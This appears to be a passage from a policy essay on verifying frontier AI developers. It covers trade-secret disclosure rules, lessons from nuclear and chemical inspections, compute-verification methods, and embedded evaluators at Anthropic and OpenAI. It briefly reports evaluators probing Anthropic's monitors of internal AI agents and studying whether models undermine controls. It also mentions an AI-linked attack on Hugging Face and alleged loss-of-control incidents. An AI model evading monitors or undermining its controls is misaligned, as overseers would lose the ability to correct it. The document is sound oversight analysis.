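The trade secret argument is weakest for safety information, as developers' conduct suggests. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models and published the results. A developer that has shown a result to its main competitors can't credibly withhold it from a regulator for fear that competitors will see it.

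Some safety techniques also have commercial value. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models behave as people wanted, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A developer may reasonably keep a new safeguard secret if it also makes the model more useful, but it has much less reason to keep secret that the old safeguard failed.

### Deciding disputes

An agency could settle most disputes in advance by agreeing on two lists. Names, model descriptions, risk summaries, emergency plans and the fact that an incident occurred would always be public, while weights, code and detailed training methods would stay confidential. Officials would then have to judge only items on neither list, such as compute figures, data sources and test details.

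For those items, the developer would identify the exact passage it wanted to withhold, explain how a competitor could use it, and list who outside the company already had it. Margoni and King similarly propose that companies file a declaration for each claimed secret and submit the sensitive details to the authority. If a claim succeeded, the developer would publish a neutral summary in place of the passage. Claims could expire after two years instead of the ten that American law allows for chemicals, because AI methods become outdated faster.

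National regulators would normally make the first decision on a trade secret claim. The agency could compare the versions of a document that a developer had filed in different countries. If a passage was blacked out in California but public in Europe, it would no longer be a secret. The agency could also run a small appeals panel of lawyers and engineers with no financial ties to developers. Because publication can't be reversed, developers would need the right to appeal beforehand, except when the public is in urgent danger.

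Margoni and King worry that authorities will lack the staff for this work. The workload looks manageable if officials examine only specific claims. If 200 frontier models each came with 20 claims, and each claim took half a day to judge, the work would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people for a year. Finding nine engineers who understand frontier training and don't work for a developer may be harder than funding their salaries.

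## Checking disclosures without exposing secrets

Even if officials judge every trade secret claim correctly, they decide only what a developer may leave out of a document and still don't know whether the rest is true. To check that, someone has to compare the document with the developer's computers and records and with what its staff say, and will probably see secrets while doing so. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have had this problem for decades, and their rules limit both what they see and what they may repeat.

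### What Iraq and Syria left out

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared there. They had no right to inspect the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. Elsewhere, Iraq was building machines that enrich uranium with huge magnets. The United States had given up this method after the Second World War as too wasteful, so few people expected Iraq to use it. In June 1991, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

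Most of what Iraq had declared was accurate, so checking the same material more carefully would hardly have helped. The IAEA now assesses whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, which requires access to places the state hasn't listed.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, spent years questioning the declaration. They took samples and interviewed officials, and Syria amended its account more than a dozen times. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. After that government fell in December 2024, the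 OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, in addition to the roughly two dozen that Syria had declared.

### Confidentiality at the two agencies

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality, a state marks the information it considers confidential, and the convention's agency classifies each document to determine who may handle it. Staff see only what their work requires. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee can see confidential information about it. Inspectors may report only facts relevant to compliance. If an employee leaks information, the director-general investigates and can punish the employee or waive their immunity from prosecution. However, the annex says the agency itself is not liable, so a company whose secret is leaked can't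 claim damages from it.

Managed access limits what inspectors see. Under the treaty's rules for challenge inspections, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item does not violate the treaty.

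Most of this would work in a data centre. A host could turn off screens, cover the labels on cables and let inspectors pick 50 of 1,000 racks to open. The inspectors could count the chips and read the serial numbers without learning what the chips were doing. But software has no equivalent of a chemical test that shows only whether a forbidden substance is present, so inspectors would need other tools to check what the chips were doing.

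The IAEA is more secretive than the OPCW. Its standard agreement with states forbids it to publish what it learns or pass it to other governments, except that its governing board may receive specific information the board needs. The agency can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the country agrees. It publishes its conclusions in an annual statement, but the public sees almost none of the evidence behind them. The statement names the countries for which the agency has concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For other countries, it gives a narrower conclusion covering only the material they declared.

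Neither agency has kept all its secrets. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran usually reach journalists within hours of going to member states. The agency denies Iran's accusation that it leaked the names of scientists who were later assassinated. In 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters.

A dispute over another Syrian attack was harder to judge. In 2019, internal documents published online showed that some OPCW staff had questioned the agency's finding that chlorine had probably been used in the town of Douma. An inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters called them whistleblowers. The OPCW stood by its report and in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. States would not have let the inspectors in without the confidentiality rule,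 but it also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency had handled its staff's disagreement fairly.

### Challenge inspections and whistleblowers

A challenge inspection lets an agency visit a suspected site that the state has not declared. Under MIRI's draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a state could request an inspection, or the agency's analysts could prompt one. A majority of the 15-member Executive Council would have to approve it. The host would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

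The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower but makes an inspection harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours of the request. Inspectors may then have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. No state is known to have requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that a government looks foolish and invites a request in return if it accuses a rival and inspectors find nothing. MIRI's rule would reduce that problem by letting the agency's analysts start the process, but the accused state would need only half the council on its side to block an inspection.

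Twenty-four hours is enough time to delete files or replace a program, but not to hide a large cluster. A thousand H100 chips usually come in 125 servers, each weighing over 100 kilograms, and officials would be watching the gates. Finding the right building is harder. If 2,000 buildings in a country could house a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 1% chance of including the right one, so the agency would need a tip.

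Whistleblowers could supply evidence of violations. The MIRI draft treaty would protect employees, suppliers, officials and anyone else who in good faith gave the agency or a member state credible information about a violation, along with their relatives. Member states would have to forbid dismissing, threatening or prosecuting the people protected, treat secrecy contracts as void where they would prevent such a report, and offer asylum and travel papers. Revealing a protected person's identity without authority would also violate the treaty.

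These promises are strong as written, but the state most likely to punish a whistleblower is the one that is cheating. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. If a hidden cluster had only a dozen staff, its owner would also have very few suspects to investigate after a leak.

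### Instruments that answer yes or no

Arms control researchers developed a device called an information barrier to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead works. A detector measures radiation from the container, a sealed computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust the box. The host fears that it might secretly record the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has built it to always show green. One remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

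A sealed computer could read an AI cluster's full records and report only whether any training run had exceeded the limit. Its answer would be reliable only if the records were accurate and complete, so inspectors would need other evidence of what the chips had done.

### Power, heat and network traffic

Electricity meters show how hard a cluster is working. If a developer's records account for 60 days of heavy computing but the meters show 90, inspectors would know to ask about the other 30 without having seen any code. Inspectors can learn more about the kind of work from network traffic. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions can often work in smaller, more separate groups. MIRI would also let the agency limit the speed of connections between chips to make training easier to distinguish from answering questions.

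These signals can be ambiguous because a legitimate scientific simulation may also use a lot of power and bandwidth. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a version of the same draft treaty, MIRI expects measurements from outside a data centre to provide only "some clues". If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors check that they stayed off.

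*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more detailed record. A device at the edge of a cluster would tap the cables and record what passed in and out, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the developer's account. Someone would still need to analyse the raw recording.

### Spot checks on a training record

Cryptography can stop a developer from rewriting its records after the fact. The method relies on a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint alone. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind for training runs in 2023, and it could work as follows:

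1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, which divides the run into segments.
2. It sends the agency a fingerprint of each copy, and of the code and data used in each segment. The files themselves stay with the developer.
3. After the run, the agency picks some segments at random.
4. Inspectors take the saved copy from the start of each chosen segment, repeat the training, and check that they get the saved copy from the end.

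Suppose 1% of the segments are false, perhaps because the chips were really training a different model at the time. If inspectors check one segment, they have a 99% chance of missing the fraud. If they check 300, the chance that they find at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95%.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the run. For a run of 1e24 FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original computing, or about 21 hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for each check, but the developer would have to store more copies of the model.

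The 95% figure assumes that the developer sends the fingerprints before it knows which segments the agency will choose, that the choice is random, and that the check recognises every false segment. If the check recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding one falls to 91%. Real checks won't be perfect, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, and a clever developer might disguise false segments within that margin. Smaller frauds are much harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have just a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

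Above all, the record has to cover all the chips. A developer with a second, undeclared cluster could pass every check, just as Iraq passed nuclear inspections while hiding a weapons program.

Repeating the training also requires the code, the data and a copy of the model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using a data centre that both sides have verified and that can process this material without revealing it. Each developer would send encrypted files there, and inspectors would receive only the result.

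### Which tools are ready

Visits, cameras, power meters and chip counts use existing technology. Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 states could not verify rules about what data centre chips compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Besides using the shared data centre, their approach would also put purpose-built verification hardware in ordinary ones. They expected AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after those five years.

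The forecast seems reasonable, but it depends on an effort that has barely begun. The network device from June 2026 is still a schematic design. Some recent chips have a protected area that can run a program and sign a statement of what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this feature still needs research before regulators can rely on it. The feature currently suits tasks on a single chip, while frontier training uses thousands at once.

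Harack and colleagues assumed a hard case in their forecast, in which developers could train large models across many small data centres, so an agreement would have to cover the small ones too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that these are the ones inspectors would struggle to find. They compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

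Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 9,000 H100s, just under that size, could reach MIRI's training ceiling of 1e24 FLOP in little more than three days. MIRI's register starts at just over 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

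Sales records help fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings housing only 15% of the total. It had looked only for large sites, using public sources, so governments could surely find more. If an agency also tracked every new chip from the factory, it would mostly need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the treaty. Starting early is valuable because every year without tracking adds chips that someone would later have to find.

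### Audits under Illinois law

Companies can begin checks without waiting for a treaty. From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual outside audits of whether large frontier developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks. The auditor would check, for example, whether a developer ran the tests it had promised. A developer with a weak framework could still pass by following it.

Lawyers differ on whether Illinois officials receive the full report. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* suggests that the state and the public both receive a summarised and redacted report. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and only the public version is a redacted summary. The second arrangement would be much more useful, because officials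 could check whether the summary was fair.

It isn't clear who will do the audits of AI developers that Illinois law requires. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors have licences, shared standards and regulators, while AI evaluators are mostly small nonprofits that choose their own methods. The objection is fair, but the law gives the field about 18 months to prepare, and a legal requirement creates paying customers. The greater danger may be that accounting firms fill the gap by checking paperwork without ever testing a model.

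SB 315 also protects employees who report problems. Large developers must set up anonymous internal reporting channels and tell staff about their rights. According to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general, who can seek up to $3 million for each violation of the law.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" too. At the end of the month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the one-page, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that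 it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. The accord therefore gives evaluators no specific right to see or publish anything.

Evaluators had already tried working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first trial. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Reuters reported that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

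Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish under the new arrangements, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

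Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

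Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more than SecureBio and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they assess.

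Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, fits that principle badly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

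### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside the company for four months.
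- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The work lasts six weeks.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish some of what it learns.

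*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that its terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

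Critics said this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without having been approved in advance by OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

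In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, remaining staff may hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward, especially if the company has to know about the conversation first.

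Mowshowitz thinks the arrangements probably satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. The comparison with Anthropic supports his view, since METR has broad access there but can study only one training run at OpenAI. Both companies still chose their evaluators and wrote many of the rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, a detailed public report at least every three months, and access to whatever an evaluator requests unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

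### Who should see what

An agency would need rules that don't depend on what each developer offers. The graded access scheme below combines the nuclear, chemical and company precedents. In this scheme, accredited experts include embedded evaluators and auditors, and inspectors work for the agency.

| Information | Public | Accredited experts | Other states | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | National total | National total | National total and number of large sites | Location and serial number of each chip |
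| Large training runs | Number each year | Full records of the runs they assess | Date and approximate size, in advance | Exact FLOP, fingerprints and random segments |
| Safety tests | Results, failures and number of attempts | Full methods and access to the model | The public version | Proof that the developer ran the required tests |
| Model weights and training code | Nothing | Supervised use on the developer's premises | Nothing | Result of a rerun in a sealed data centre |
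| Incidents | Basic facts, and advice once it is safe | Logs and staff interviews | Urgent warning if their people or systems are at risk | Logs and staff interviews |
| Data centre security | Nothing | Only what a security review needs | Nothing | Only what a visit makes unavoidable |
| Outcome of a check | Conclusion, refused access and important redactions | Full report | Evidence, if there is a violation | Everything |
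| Whistleblower's identity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A few named officials, if strictly necessary |

Inspectors see more about the chips than experts do, but less about how a model behaves. An inspector who only has to establish whether a training run was too large doesn't need to know how the model answers questions about viruses. Splitting the information this way also limits what a single leak can expose.

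The evidence that other states receive after a violation is the disclosure most likely to cause trouble. Those states can't be expected to impose sanctions on the agency's word alone, but an accused state may claim that the evidence contains military secrets. The agency could first show the evidence to a small group of experts from countries that both sides accept.

### Whether closed checks replace public accountability

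Critics of confidential reviews fear that companies will answer every awkward question by saying that an evaluator has looked into it. The public would then have to trust a small organisation that depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood provided some evidence for this when they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They still stood by their findings on Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received.

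Defenders reply that many checks would not happen at all unless they were confidential. No company would publish a working guide to evading its monitoring systems, so without confidential access METR could not have found the weaknesses at Anthropic in March. States would not have admitted nuclear inspectors either if every measurement had been made public.

The defenders are right about information that was never going to be public, but their argument doesn't justify using a closed review to replace documents that developers already publish or could publish safely. Test results in a system card should stay there even if an evaluator has also seen them. Evaluators should always be free to say what they asked for and did not get, as Apollo is, so that readers can give less weight to a reassuring conclusion if they know, for example, that the company refused to show its internal messages.

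Public authorities also need access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The courts have yet to test that claim, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an evaluator may only request. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the developer's board and, as a last resort, to a government body. Apollo might do this if OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee had said. Apollo can already disclose the refusal publicly, and a regulator with legal powers could then demand the evidence.
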